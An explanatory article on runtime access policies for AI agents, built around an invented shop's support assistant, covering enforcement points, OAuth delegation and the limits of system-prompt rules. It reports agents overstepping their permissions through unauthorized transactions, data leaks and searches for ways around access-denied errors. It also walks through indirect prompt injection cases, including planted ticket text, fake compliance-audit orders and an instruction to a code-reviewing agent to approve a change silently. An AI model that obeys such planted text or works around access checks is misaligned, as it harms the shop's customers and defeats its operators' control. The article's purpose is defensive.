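# Policies for what a deployed AI model may read and call while it runs

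## What a runtime access policy is and where it acts

A runtime access policy is a set of rules on what a deployed AI model may read, which functions and outside services it may call, and where it may send data while it runs. The rules apply to agents, which are language models together with the software that carries out the actions the models propose. Companies use agents to answer customers, query databases, edit code and send email, and in all these jobs the model chooses each step as it goes. Software outside the model checks each step against the rules before it takes effect and blocks any step that breaks them.

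The example throughout is an invented online shop with a support assistant, an agent that has five tools, meaning functions that the software runs at the model's request. `read_ticket` fetches a customer's complaint, `get_customer` fetches a customer's record, `run_report` runs a database query written in SQL, `issue_refund` pays money back, and `send_email` sends a message. Ada, a clerk, uses the assistant to work through support tickets. She serves customers in the EU and may refund up to 200 euros.

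### Policy-as-code and its parts

Policy-as-code means writing access rules as versioned, testable code that software enforces. The rules live in their own file, so the security team can review each change, and an automatic test can try a refund of 201 euros in Ada's name and confirm that the policy refuses it. Many programs start with rules scattered through the code, with one developer putting the refund limit inside the refund function and another putting a check on recipients inside the email function. According to the tianpan.co blog post *Policy-as-Code for Agents* (2026), the usual result is that when a new compliance requirement arrives six months later, nobody can find every place where the rule has to change.

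Suppose the model proposes to refund 45 euros to customer c-318. A policy needs four kinds of fact to settle whether the refund may go ahead. The principal is the identity in whose name the request comes, here simply Ada. The action is the operation, a refund of a given amount. The resource is whatever the action touches, in this case the customer's account. The context is anything else that matters, such as the time of day or the ticket that Ada has open. Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale (2026), in *Authorization API 1.0*, set out a standard form for such requests, with the word "subject" for the principal. In that form the refund looks like this:

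```json
{
  "subject":  { "type": "user", "id": "ada",
                "properties": { "region": "EU", "refund_limit_eur": 200 } },
  "action":   { "name": "issue_refund",
                "properties": { "amount_eur": 45 } },
  "resource": { "type": "customer", "id": "c-318",
                "properties": { "region": "EU" } },
  "context":  { "open_ticket": "t-5012", "ticket_customer": "c-318" }
}
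```

An enforcement point intercepts the refund before it runs, gathers the facts and sends them to a decision point, which evaluates the policy and returns an answer. The enforcement point then releases or blocks the refund accordingly. Because the two components are separate, the shop can put enforcement points in a dozen places and still keep its rules in one place.

The standard allows only two answers, true and false. Agents often need a third, "ask", for actions that a person should confirm. *Agentao* (2026), a runtime for agents that use tools, maps every proposed call to allow, prompt or deny. A decision point that follows the Authorization API can come close by returning false with a hint, such as that the user must first log in by a stronger method. The shop must also decide what happens when no rule matches a request. Under default deny, a request fails unless a rule permits it.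 If a check crashes halfway, Gazitt and colleagues count an error in a single decision as a refusal, but some of the systems below let the action through.

Attribute-based access control uses rules over facts like these. Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues (2014), in a definition written for US federal agencies, describe it as deciding each request by evaluating attributes of the subject, the object, the operation and sometimes the environment against a policy. Role-based access control is simpler and attaches permissions to job titles, such as allowing clerks to issue refunds. Ada's rule is hard to express with roles because it compares facts. The customer's region has to match the clerk's, and the amount has to stay within that clerk's limit. With roles alone, the shop would need a separate role for every combination of region and limit, and it still could not tie a request to the open ticket.

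Languages for writing such rules are more than twenty years old. The standards body OASIS ratified XACML, an XML-based policy language whose architecture has separate decision and enforcement points, in 2003. Newer languages include Rego, which Open Policy Agent uses and which descends from the database query language Datalog, and Amazon's open-source Cedar. The Authorization API standardises only the messages between the decision and enforcement points and leaves the choice of language open.

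### Rules for operators and rules for the running model

The shop needs rules for the assistant and for the people who look after it. An operator policy governs what people and deployment pipelines may do to a system: deploy it, configure it, update it or shut it down. Both kinds of rule use the same vocabulary.

| | Operator policy | Runtime access policy |
|---|---|---|
| Example | Only the release team may deploy version 12 | The assistant may read only the customer on the open ticket |
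| Principal | A member of the release team | Ada, acting through the assistant |
| Action | Deploy | `get_customer` |
| Resource | Version 12 of the assistant | One customer's record |
| Context | Perhaps test results or a sign-off | The ticket open at this moment |
| Time of the check | Once per release | Every call |

One policy engine can evaluate both the release rule and the rule on customer records. The shop needs an answer on releases a few times a month, but it needs one on customer records several times in one conversation, and that answer depends on a fact that changes whenever Ada opens another ticket.

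Checking that often adds little delay, at least for rules written in code. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) built a monitor called FORGE that checks an agent's actions against rules in Datalog. With 32 agents running at once, the median check took 0.72 milliseconds as measured from the agent's side, far less time than a model usually takes to write a sentence.

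### One turn of the agent

A language model only produces output; other software has to act on it. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the documentation for its Claude models, describes how this works. The application sends the model a message and descriptions of the available tools. The model replies with a tool call, a structured request with the tool's name and arguments. The application runs the function and sends the result back with the conversation so far. This cycle repeats until the model stops requesting tools.

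A rule can act at each handover. For example, Ada opens ticket t-5012, in which a customer reports that a kettle arrived broken, and types a request to refund the customer if the shop's terms allow it.

1. The assistant has already started, and its software has loaded a configuration and a list of tools. A rule at this stage can leave a tool off the list. The model will then have no description of it to work from.
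2. Ada's request arrives. A rule can inspect the text before the model receives it.
3. The software retrieves documents, perhaps two passages from the shop's returns guide, and adds them to the prompt. A rule can filter the search so that passages closed to Ada never come back. Another can examine the whole assembled prompt just before the model runs.
4. The model, after fetching the ticket with `read_ticket`, proposes `get_customer` with the argument c-318. A rule can inspect the model's raw output. The rule about the open ticket belongs a moment later, just before execution, when the enforcement point can compare c-318 with the customer on ticket t-5012.
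5. The software executes the call. The database behind the tool can apply permissions of its own and return only EU customers.
6. The result returns to the model. A rule can strip out fields first, since a refund for a kettle does not require the customer's date of birth.
7. The model reads the result and proposes `issue_refund`, then `send_email`. Steps 4 to 6 repeat for each.
8. The model writes its closing answer to Ada. A rule can check that text before it leaves the agent, and the software can write a log of the session.

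Microsoft's Agent Control Specification, an open format for attaching policies to agents, lists eight such points: startup, input, before and after each model call, before and after each tool call, output, and shutdown. All eight are in the software that hosts the agent. The database permissions in step 5 are worth having because they are outside the host and keep working when it has a bug. The specification has no separate point for retrieval. If the search runs as a tool, the tool checks cover it. Otherwise, the check before the model call is the first to cover the search results.

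Microsoft observes that policy engines such as Open Policy Agent and Cedar contain no model of this loop. They evaluate the facts they receive, and someone else has to decide when to call them and which facts to send. The Agent Control Specification standardises that part, but each check is still independent of the others, so the host has to supply all the session information the rule requires, including earlier calls and approvals. The shop's own software must therefore look up which customer belongs to ticket t-5012, because if the model filled in that field, a wrong value could make a forbidden request look permitted.

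Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common interface through which servers offer functions to models. The protocol's tool specification, *Tools* (2026), lets a server vary its list of tools with the caller's authorization. It requires servers to validate inputs and implement access controls, but it doesn't specify how to control access, and it only recommends that a human be able to refuse a call. Microsoft notes in a post on securing the protocol that it has no built-in step for evaluating policy before a call runs, so whoever deploys the agent has to add one. One option is to put a gateway between the agent and its tools, as AWS describes in *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*. The gateway runs outside the agent's own code and checks each request against Cedar policies, using the user's identity and the tool's inputs.

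Some calls never pass through the customer's software. Anthropic runs web search, web fetching and code execution on its own servers, and these calls have usually finished by the time the application receives the response. A check that the shop places before its own tool calls therefore cannot stop such a search. The shop's main decision comes in step 1, when it chooses whether to enable the tool.

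### Why an instruction in the prompt is not enforcement

The shop could instead write its rules into the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. The prompt could tell the model to look up only the customer on the open ticket and never refund more than 200 euros. This is easy to do, and Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) acknowledge in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* that it makes an agent statistically less likely to break the rules. But they object that nothing stops the action if the model proposes it anyway. If the model sends the refund tool a well-formed call for 900 euros, the tool will pay the full amount.

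The instruction also reaches the model as text, in the same stream as Ada's request, the retrieved passages and the tool results. An attacker may have written some of those, since a customer can put anything in a ticket. Text like this is called a prompt injection when it makes the model follow someone else's instructions.

Palumbo and colleagues tested a prompt rule against such an attack. They gave an agent running on GPT-4.1-mini a set of classified files, an email tool and an instruction not to leak data, then asked it to summarise an outside document. The document contained planted orders, presented as a mandatory compliance audit, to email top-secret material to an external address. The agent obeyed them in all five runs. With FORGE in place, none of the five runs leaked data under any of three policy settings, and the agent still sent harmless summaries every time. The prompt rule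 gave no further protection once the model was deceived, though five runs of one small model against one attack don't establish how often a current model would be.

Models also break written rules when no attacker is involved. In a system of agents that search US drug labels for side effects, agents needed a supervisor's approval before each session of queries. When only the prompt stated this rule, Palumbo and colleagues counted 40 unapproved queries across 15 runs, and no run fully complied. When FORGE blocked an unapproved query, it returned the reason, and the agent obtained approval and tried again. All 15 runs still reached the correct answer, though the average run time rose from 59 to 67 seconds.

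The operator may not notice the violation. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, studied a simulated airline help desk whose cancellation tool can cancel a booking even when the fare rules forbid it. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, 78% of failures left the database wrong without any error from a tool. They then added four "gates", small programs that check the proposed call against the current database before any change, and the share of tasks completed correctly rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. Nearly all of the gain came from one gate, which checks whether a booking is eligible for cancellation. Another gate was right only 5% of the times it fired, so a rule enforced in code can still be a bad rule. These gates also fail open, meaning that if one crashes, the call goes ahead. Microsoft's specification blocks the call instead, which seems safer for a tool that pays out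 money.

Stronger models narrow the gap but don't close it. GPT-5.2 still attempted forbidden changes in the airline test, and the gates raised its success from 61.2% to 71.6%. Reddy and colleagues call this result suggestive because it comes from five runs per task and has not been replicated. Palumbo and colleagues ran three models on the same airline tasks with and without FORGE. Average success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% with FORGE, although Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 82.5% to 81.0%. On the benchmark's retail tasks, the average rose only from 86.3% to 87.4%. The likely reason, according to Reddy and colleagues, is that the retail tools already check their own preconditions, so a forbidden cancellation produces an error and changes nothing. Newer models will probably break written rules less often than any of these, so the case for a check would then rest less on raising average success and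 more on preventing rare violations such as a 900-euro refund.

A check restricts only the calls that pass through it. The guarantee from Palumbo and colleagues holds only if the monitor intercepts every relevant action before it takes effect and receives accurate facts. The first condition can easily fail with the shop's tools. A rule that limits `get_customer` to c-318 does not protect other customers' records if `run_report` accepts an SQL query over the whole customer table.

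## Why rules written for human operators do not cover a running model

The release team approved five tools for the shop's assistant, including `run_report`. An operator policy can check who gave that approval, whether the tests passed, and whether version 12 is the version the team tested, but it does not check the calls the assistant makes once it is running. If forty clerks each handle fifty tickets a day and each ticket takes four tool calls, the assistant makes 8,000 calls a day under that one approval, and any of them could query the whole customer table.

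Computer security has had a principle against this gap since 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* listed complete mediation among eight design principles for secure systems. Under complete mediation, the system checks every access to every object for authority. Saltzer and Schroeder applied the principle to maintenance, recovery and shutdown as well as to normal operation, so it calls for both kinds of policy. They were also skeptical of reusing the result of an earlier check, because authority can change in the meantime. When Ada closes ticket t-5012 and opens the next one, a stored permission to read customer c-318 has to lapse.

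A thorough review at release could make later checks unnecessary if the reviewers knew what the program would do. They nearly know this for a nightly billing job, because they can read its code and see which tables it opens, but they can't predict what the assistant will do this way.

### Actions that nobody can list in advance

The shop can write a rule for each of the few things operators do to a system. The release team can also list the assistant's tools, but not every way the model might use them. `send_email` takes any text and any address, and the query the model writes for `run_report` depends on the ticket, Ada's wording and the result of the previous call.

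OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how often models got such choices wrong in tests. OpenAI placed its models in simulated workplace applications with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complicated permissions, but every task could be completed safely. GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorized transactions at a rate of 38.0%, and the newer GPT-6 Astra at 6.8%. With written instructions on when to ask the user for confirmation, the rates fell to 7.4% and 4.3%. Astra leaked data at about the same rate with the instructions (4.5%) as without them (4.3%). OpenAI designed these tasks to provoke mistakes, so the rates in ordinary work should be lower.

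In another test, OpenAI counted how often the models looked for a way around a barrier, such as an access-denied error. Sol did so in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%, mostly in low-stakes situations and without the deployed product's safeguards. At the shop, if `get_customer` returned a refusal, a model could turn to `run_report`, which the release team also approved.

### Instructions that arrive inside data

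The operator policy can treat a release team member's request to deploy version 12 as an expression of that person's wishes, but a request from the assistant may express the wishes of whoever wrote the last document it read. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term indirect prompt injection for injections that reach the model through material it retrieves, and demonstrated such attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat and other systems. The paper argued that processing retrieved text can amount to running someone else's code, because the text can steer which services the application calls. For example, a customer of the shop could write in a ticket that company procedure requires sending a copy of the full order history to an outside address.

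The underlying weakness is older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The staff had given the compiler permission to write files in a system directory so that it could record usage statistics there. That directory also held the company's billing file. One user named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing information was lost.

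Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy. It held some authority from the user who ran it and some from its licence, and it could not specify which authority applied to a given write. Hardy observed that its code was correct when the programmers wrote it and became wrong when the staff added the licence. An operator policy would have allowed that change, since authorised people were giving a trusted program a permission it needed. The damage came later, through a user's input during normal operation.

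The assistant is in much the same position as the compiler. It works for Ada, but `run_report` may log in to the database with an account that belongs to the shop. A customer has neither Ada's authority nor the shop's, yet the customer's text can influence how the model uses both. The compiler's user could only supply a file name where the program expected one, whereas a customer writing a support ticket can propose anything the tools allow.

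Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable token that identifies an object and grants the right to use it. The compiler would hold one token for the statistics file and receive another from the user for the debugging output. A user without a token for the billing file could not make the compiler write to it. The shop could give the assistant a token that works only for the customer on the open ticket. This would protect everyone else's records, although planted text could still make the model misuse c-318's record.

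### How often models follow injected instructions

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public measurement, a competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 injection attempts against 13 models. An attempt generally counted as a success only if the model took the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it. Every model was vulnerable to some attempts, and the success rate was higher against agents that call tools (4.82%) than against agents that write code (2.51%).

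The figures are higher without the requirement of concealment. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, twice its official rate, and the most resistant models did so in 1% to 3%. These figures are more relevant to an access policy, because a refund to the wrong person costs the shop the same amount whether or not the assistant tells Ada about it.

Developers have since reported large improvements. The next table adds results from OpenAI, from VentureBeat's coverage of Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, and from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Several rows mention Gray Swan, the security company that hosted the competition and turned the successful attacks into a benchmark.

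| Model | Test | Attacks that succeeded | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Competition, per attempt | 8.5% | Dziemian and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Competition, per attempt | 0.5% | Dziemian and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser agent without safeguards, per attempt | 31.5% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser agent with safeguards, per attempt | 0.5% | VentureBeat |
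| Claude Opus 5 | Browser agent, 129 scenarios | 0% | The Decoder |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan benchmark, within 15 attempts | 27.0% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan benchmark, within 15 attempts | 8.5% | OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark, within 15 attempts | 2.0% | The Decoder |

Only rows from the same test can be compared. Opus 4.8 looks far worse than the older Opus 4.5, but Anthropic tested Opus 4.8 in a different setting, against an attacker that revises its attacks based on their results.

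How well a defence appears to work depends heavily on the attacker used to test it. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues retested 12 published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time. One defence repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model keeps following it. Stock attacks succeeded against it as little as 1% of the time, while adapted attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. One successful attack presented the malicious steps as a credential check that had to be completed before the user's task.

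Automation also helps attackers. OpenAI built an attacking model, GPT-Red, and ran it on scenarios from the same competition series. GPT-Red found a working attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, while human testers found one in 13%. Dziemian and colleagues describe their own rates as an upper bound on single-turn vulnerability because participants could see the whole conversation and the exact action to trigger, which a real attacker usually can't. Given the GPT-Red result, it's probably safer to treat those rates as a bound on what those participants could do.

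A low success rate also adds up over many attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At 0.5% per attempt, someone who files 200 tickets has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. The real figure could be much lower or much higher, because success depends on the situation. Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios and withstood every attack in the rest. But continued attempts did produce more successes in the competition, at a roughly constant rate.

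Even the best results leave some doubt about whether a model can resist prompt injection. The software developer Willison (2026) discussed an assistant on Claude Opus 4.6 that had withstood 6,000 attempts to extract a secret, but he still would not recommend a production system in which one injection could do irreversible damage. By a common statistical rule of thumb, no successes in 6,000 independent tries is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.05%, and that limit applies only to the kinds of attack people tried. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from a security vendor, reports successful attacks on frontier models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. These rates may be low enough to let a model read customers' tickets, but they seem too high to rely on the model's judgement alone to stop a malicious ticket from triggering a payment.

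### Restraints that work on people

Rules for human staff can be loose because limited time, habit and the fear of dismissal also restrict what staff do. Ada's login may have given her access to every EU customer's record long before the shop had an AI assistant. She looked at perhaps fifty a day, since each took a minute and she had no reason to open the rest. With the same login, the assistant can read them all in one query.

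Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege addresses this excess. Every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". But the assistant's job changes with each ticket. A permission granted at release has to be wide enough for every possible ticket, so it is too wide for any particular one, and only a check during the run can narrow it to c-318. Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, finds the same mismatch in a UK government test, where agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet without escaping their sandbox because they could do more than anyone had intended.

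Rules written for people can also depend on people working slowly. According to InfoQ's *QCon San Francisco 2026* (2026), Google's Amanda Walker describes agents as an insider risk that operates at machine speed. Suppose the shop caps each clerk's refunds at 1,000 euros a day and Ada has already paid out 800. She sets the assistant to work on twenty tickets at once, and each run proposes a refund of 200 euros. If all twenty checks read the total before any payment registers, every refund appears to fit under the cap, and the day's total reaches 4,800 euros. A clerk who issues one refund every few minutes would never expose this flaw. To fix it, the software has to check the total and reserve the amount in a single step.

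A supervisor who reviews the day's refunds would catch the error only afterwards, and only if the records are good. Zorz (2026), in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, reports that 70% of organisations let agents act without human sign-off, while only 49% can audit every action an agent takes.

Records that are harmless individually can cause harm when combined. Saltzer and Schroeder noted that people may infer data from statistics without access to the data itself. Suppose the shop restricts `run_report` to averages. One report shows that the eleven customers in a village spent an average of 100 euros each, or 1,100 in total. Another shows that the ten who joined before March spent an average of 95 each, or 950 in total. The eleventh customer therefore spent 150 euros. Neither query was about an individual, so a rule that checks each query separately would permit both. A clerk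 could do the same calculation but would rarely have a reason to, while a model trying to answer a question about that customer may combine the two queries as a matter of course.

Finally, the shop can discipline Ada, but it can't fine or dismiss a model. Saltzer and Schroeder pointed out that contracts and other outside mechanisms can provide some of the protection that a computer doesn't, and that the label on a secret document works partly because whoever ignores it risks severe penalties. The shop also doesn't know the model as it knows a new clerk. In *AI agents need more than access control* (2026), a VentureBeat article sponsored by the network company Cisco, Cisco's Matt Caulfield notes that employers spend weeks interviewing people and checking their backgrounds, but take on agents in minutes. Training can replace part of these safeguards, and the improvement from Sol to Astra suggests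 that it does. Still, wherever the staff handbook relied on a clerk's fear of consequences, the shop now needs a rule that software enforces.

### Whether existing access management is enough

Programs have acted without a person at the keyboard for decades. They log in through service accounts, which are identities that belong to software, and companies already know how to issue, limit and revoke them. One can reasonably argue that an agent is just another program. In *Securing AI Agent Systems*, Wallsten and Lam (2026) reviewed more than 80 comments to the US standards agency NIST and found that the most common position, shared by Amazon and Microsoft, was to extend existing security frameworks instead of building a new one.

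*Practical Zero-Trust Controls for Production AI Agents* (Trent, 2026) gives a practitioner's version. The agent has its own identity and never uses a person's account. Each tool has its own permissions, so an agent that can read mail can't automatically send it. A person approves any change to data outside the agent's own workspace, or at least gets a prominent notification.

Most of this is right. Existing systems handle credentials and revocation well, and splitting the mail permission would limit many injections with little downside. For some agents, nothing more is necessary. If the shop ran a second assistant that could only read its public returns guide and answer questions about it, a service account with access only to the guide's folder would be enough.

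The argument fails where it assumes that the program is predictable. The billing job's account may have rights over the entire database, but the job uses only what its code calls for, and changing the code requires another release and another operator check. With the support assistant, the text of a ticket can change which rights the model uses without a release. A permission to send email covers both a reply to the customer and a copy of the order history sent to a stranger. To tell them apart, the decision point needs the recipient and the open ticket at the moment of the call.

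Monitoring has a similar gap. In the stranger's case, an authorised account makes an authorised call, so an alarm for unauthorised access doesn't go off. According to Wallsten and Lam, Anthropic and Microsoft both told NIST that existing federal rules on security incidents don't fit cases where an authorised agent causes harm.

The two camps disagree less than they seem to. Many of the same commenters treat agents as different in kind from ordinary software, and several, including Perplexity and CrowdStrike, ask for at least one enforcement layer outside the model that applies fixed rules. Whether that layer counts as an extension or as something new matters to whoever writes the standard. In either case, the shop can keep its identity system and policy engine if it adds a check on each call and supplies that check with facts about the task.

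### Where the two kinds of policy meet

Operating a system and running inside it are harder to separate when an agent does the operating. Suppose the shop's developers use a coding agent that fixes a bug in the support assistant and calls a `deploy` tool to release version 13. The call is both a deployment and a tool call by a running model, so both policies apply. The operator policy covers whether the tests passed and who signed off. The runtime access policy covers whether this agent may deploy to this system for this task, and perhaps whether it has read text from outside the company during the session.

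The sign-off needs particular care if another agent reviews the code. Dziemian and colleagues report an attack from the competition in which text planted in a proposed code change instructed the reviewing agent to approve it at once and not to describe what the code did. Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of separation of privilege, a lock that needs two keys is stronger than a lock that needs one, as long as different parties hold the keys. Two agents that read the same planted text could both be misled by it, so at least one approval should come from a person who has looked at the change.

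Human operators edit the runtime policy. A developer who raises Ada's refund limit from 200 to 2,000 euros changes one number in one file, and the decision point then approves refunds up to ten times as large. Saltzer and Schroeder showed that to find out whether a user named O'Hara could ever read a certain file, one must check whether O'Hara has access now, whether O'Hara may change the permissions, and whether O'Hara may change who may change them.

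The same chain applies to the coding agent, which can raise the refund limit without calling `issue_refund` if it can write to the folder that holds the refund rule. The coding agent's runtime policy must therefore block writes to that folder, and the operator policy must require a person's approval for any change to the rule, including one made during a routine bug fix.

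## Deciding whose authority the model acts under

So far the principal on every request has been Ada, although the model proposes the calls and the assistant's software sends them. The assistant could instead act under its own identity, either in its own right or on Ada's behalf. The choice affects who is responsible for a mistake and how much an attacker gains by misleading the model.

### As the user, as itself, or as both

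The quickest option is to give the assistant Ada's login. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, describes this as a common pattern among individuals and companies. Letting an agent operate a web browser in Ada's session has much the same effect because, as *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) points out, outside services can't see that an agent is at work. Ada's existing permissions still apply, so she can't use the assistant to see a record she couldn't open herself. But her login also opens things the assistant never needs, such as her payslips, and a planted instruction in a ticket could get the assistant to open those too. Because the log shows only Ada, if a customer receives 200 euros by mistake, the shop can't tell from the log whether she clicked the button or the model proposed the refund.

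The shop could instead give the assistant a service account. The log then separates the assistant's actions from Ada's, and the shop can disable the assistant without locking Ada out. This suits a job that runs without a user, such as a nightly search for unanswered tickets. It is riskier for an assistant that many people share. If other clerks serve customers in the US, the account needs access to those customers' records too, so Ada could ask the assistant for an American customer's record and get it. An attacker who misleads the model gains the same broad access, and the log doesn't show which clerk the assistant was working for.

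Under delegation, each request carries both the agent's identity and the user's. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, prefers this to impersonation for anything beyond simple operations. In an example from its *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), an invoice-processing agent has narrow rights of its own and also receives a credential for the employee who starts the session. A sample rule lets the agent make a payment only if it has the invoice role, the employee is an accounts analyst, the amount is at most 5,000, the company has approved the supplier, and a risk score is below 70.

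Delegation takes more work to set up. For example, an old database may accept only one login per connection. The shop can check both identities at an enforcement point in front of the database, but the database's own log will still show only one account.

### The intersection rule

Once a request carries both identities, the shop can require that Ada and the assistant each have permission for it. A further limit comes from the task. If each *P* stands for a set of permitted actions, then:

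*P*(effective) = *P*(user) ∩ *P*(agent) ∩ *P*(task)

Ada may refund up to 200 euros to customers in the EU. The shop has registered the assistant for refunds of up to 100 euros in all regions. The task is ticket t-5012, which belongs to customer c-318. An action is in the intersection only if it satisfies every limit, so the assistant may refund up to 100 euros, only to c-318, and only if c-318 is in the EU.

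| Proposed refund | Ada's limits | Assistant's limits | Ticket | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 euros to c-318, in the EU | Pass | Pass | Pass | Allow |
| 150 euros to c-318, in the EU | Pass | Fail | Pass | Refuse |
| 45 euros to c-402, in the EU | Pass | Pass | Fail | Refuse |
| 45 euros to c-318, after a move to Norway | Fail | Pass | Pass | Refuse |

Ada can still pay the 150 euros herself through the ordinary refund screen, so the lower limit only slows her down a little. It also means that planted text can trigger a refund of at most 100 euros per call, and only to the customer whose ticket is open, though that customer may be the attacker. The intersection does not stop a second refund of 100 euros on the same ticket. Preventing that requires a rule that counts earlier calls.

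The task limit's usefulness depends on how it is chosen. Some systems in the survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) may use a model to select the permissions for each task. If that model is misled, it could choose permissions that are too wide. These would still be within Ada's and the assistant's limits, but the task limit would add no protection. The shop can avoid this by taking the customer's number from the open ticket, as it already does for `get_customer`.

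Sometimes the intersection is too strict. The shop might want the assistant to consider a customer's fraud score, which clerks aren't allowed to see. If the assistant could read the score under its own rights, it might repeat the number in its answer to Ada. A safer design is a tool that reads the score under a separate identity and returns only "refund normally" or "refer to a supervisor". Ada would learn roughly how high the score was, but not the exact number.

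### How a request carries both identities

Most of the machinery comes from OAuth, a standard that lets a user give an application access to a service without handing over a password. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) observes that OAuth, despite its full name of Open Authorization, mainly deals with delegating access. For a refund, it could work like this:

1. Ada logs in to the shop's authorization server, the service that issues credentials, and allows the assistant to act for her. The assistant's software receives an access token, a time-limited credential with one or more scopes. A scope is a short string, such as `refunds:issue`, that stands for a kind of request.
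2. The software proves its own identity. One way is SPIFFE, a framework for giving cryptographic identities to running programs, or "workloads". Its companion software, SPIRE, checks facts about the program, such as which machine it runs on, and issues a short-lived identity document. The shop then doesn't have to store a permanent password for the assistant.
3. The software presents Ada's token and its own credential to the authorization server and requests a new token for the refund server. This step is called token exchange.
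4. The authorization server checks both and issues a token with separate fields for the user and the agent. *AI Identity* (2026) contrasts this with an agent that replays the user's original token, which leaves the receiving service unable to see that an agent is involved.
5. The software attaches the new token to the `issue_refund` call. The refund server checks that the token is genuine, current and meant for this server, and sends the facts to the decision point, which applies the intersection rule.

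The contents of the new token might look like this:

```json
{
  "sub": "ada",
  "act": { "sub": "spiffe://shop.example/support-assistant" },
  "aud": "refund-server",
  "scope": "refunds:issue",
  "authorization_details": [
    { "type": "refund", "customer": "c-318", "max_amount_eur": 100 }
  ],
  "exp": 1796465100
}
```

The `sub` field identifies the user, and `act` identifies the agent acting for her. The `aud` (audience) field names the only server that should accept the token, and `exp` gives the expiry time in seconds since 1970. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends lifetimes of seconds to minutes for such tokens.

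The model never needs to see the access token. If the surrounding software keeps the token out of the model's reach, the model can't reveal it, even when a planted instruction tells it to. Tokens can still leak through logs or configuration files, and anyone who finds an ordinary token can use it until it expires. *Back to the Future* recommends extensions such as DPoP, which makes the sender prove it holds a matching cryptographic key. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting tokens from exposure and misuse.

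SPIFFE can confirm which program is running but not what the model has read, so an assistant keeps its valid identity after reading a malicious ticket. The Coalition for Secure AI adds a check for a different attack, in which someone replaces the approved model while the agent keeps its credentials. For higher-risk agents, it wants the software to compare the loaded code and model with a signed list before granting access.

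### What a scope cannot express

The scope `refunds:issue` covers refunds in general. *Overlaying Governance* explains that scopes limit what an application may do for a user but don't define what the user may do. A refund server that checked only the scope would accept a refund of 900 euros in Ada's name. The shop could create narrower scopes such as `refunds:issue:eu:100`, but these would multiply just as roles do.

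Rich Authorization Requests, an extension of OAuth, replace the short string with structured data. For example, the `authorization_details` field in Ada's token can hold the customer and the maximum amount. The authorization server sets these values when it issues the token, so they don't change if Ada closes the ticket or her supervisor lowers her limit a minute later. The decision point therefore still has to look up the current ticket and limits. If it doesn't, a short token lifetime reduces the harm.

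Tokens also contain little information about why a call is happening. A refund requested by Ada and one triggered by planted text could carry identical tokens. The Coalition for Secure AI suggests an optional field for the agent's intent, with "process_invoice" as an example. This field would help only if ordinary software, not the model, filled it in.

Another difficulty is that a call may create something that didn't exist when the authorization server issued the token. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) considers calls that return a new resource or a new principal. Suppose `run_report` saves its result as a file and returns a download link. Permission to run the report doesn't determine who may open the file or whether the assistant may email the link, so the shop needs a rule for the file too.

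### Authorization in the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol, the common interface between agents and their tools, also uses OAuth. Its *Authorization* (2026), in the version of 28 July, makes authorization optional and describes it only for servers that communicate over HTTP. A tool server that runs as a local program should instead take its credentials from its environment. On Ada's laptop, those credentials could easily be her own, which would bring back the problems of a shared login.

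If the refund server is remote, the assistant's software first sends it a request without a token. The server refuses the request and points the software to its authorization server, ideally also listing the scopes it requires. The software opens a browser so that Ada can log in and give permission. Its authorization request includes the refund server's address, which lets the authorization server restrict the token to that server. The software then receives a temporary code, exchanges it for an access token, and attaches the token to every later request.

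The refund server must reject tokens meant for other servers, and it must not forward the tokens it receives. If it forwarded Ada's token to its card payment company and the company accepted it, the company could not tell whether the refund server, the assistant or a thief had sent the token. The refund server should instead obtain a separate token for the payment company. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* also lists Hardy's confused deputy among the attacks on servers that proxy other services.

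If the assistant later needs another permission, such as cancelling a refund, the server rejects the call and returns the name of the missing scope. The software can then request a new token with the earlier scopes plus the new one, to keep access it still needs. The assistant's permissions can therefore only grow over a long session unless the shop intervenes. Starting each ticket with a new, narrow token would keep them close to what the task requires.

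The specification doesn't guarantee that a token identifies both Ada and the assistant. It doesn't build on the token exchange standard or define how the authorization server works internally. A shop that wants both identities in the token has to configure the server to include them.

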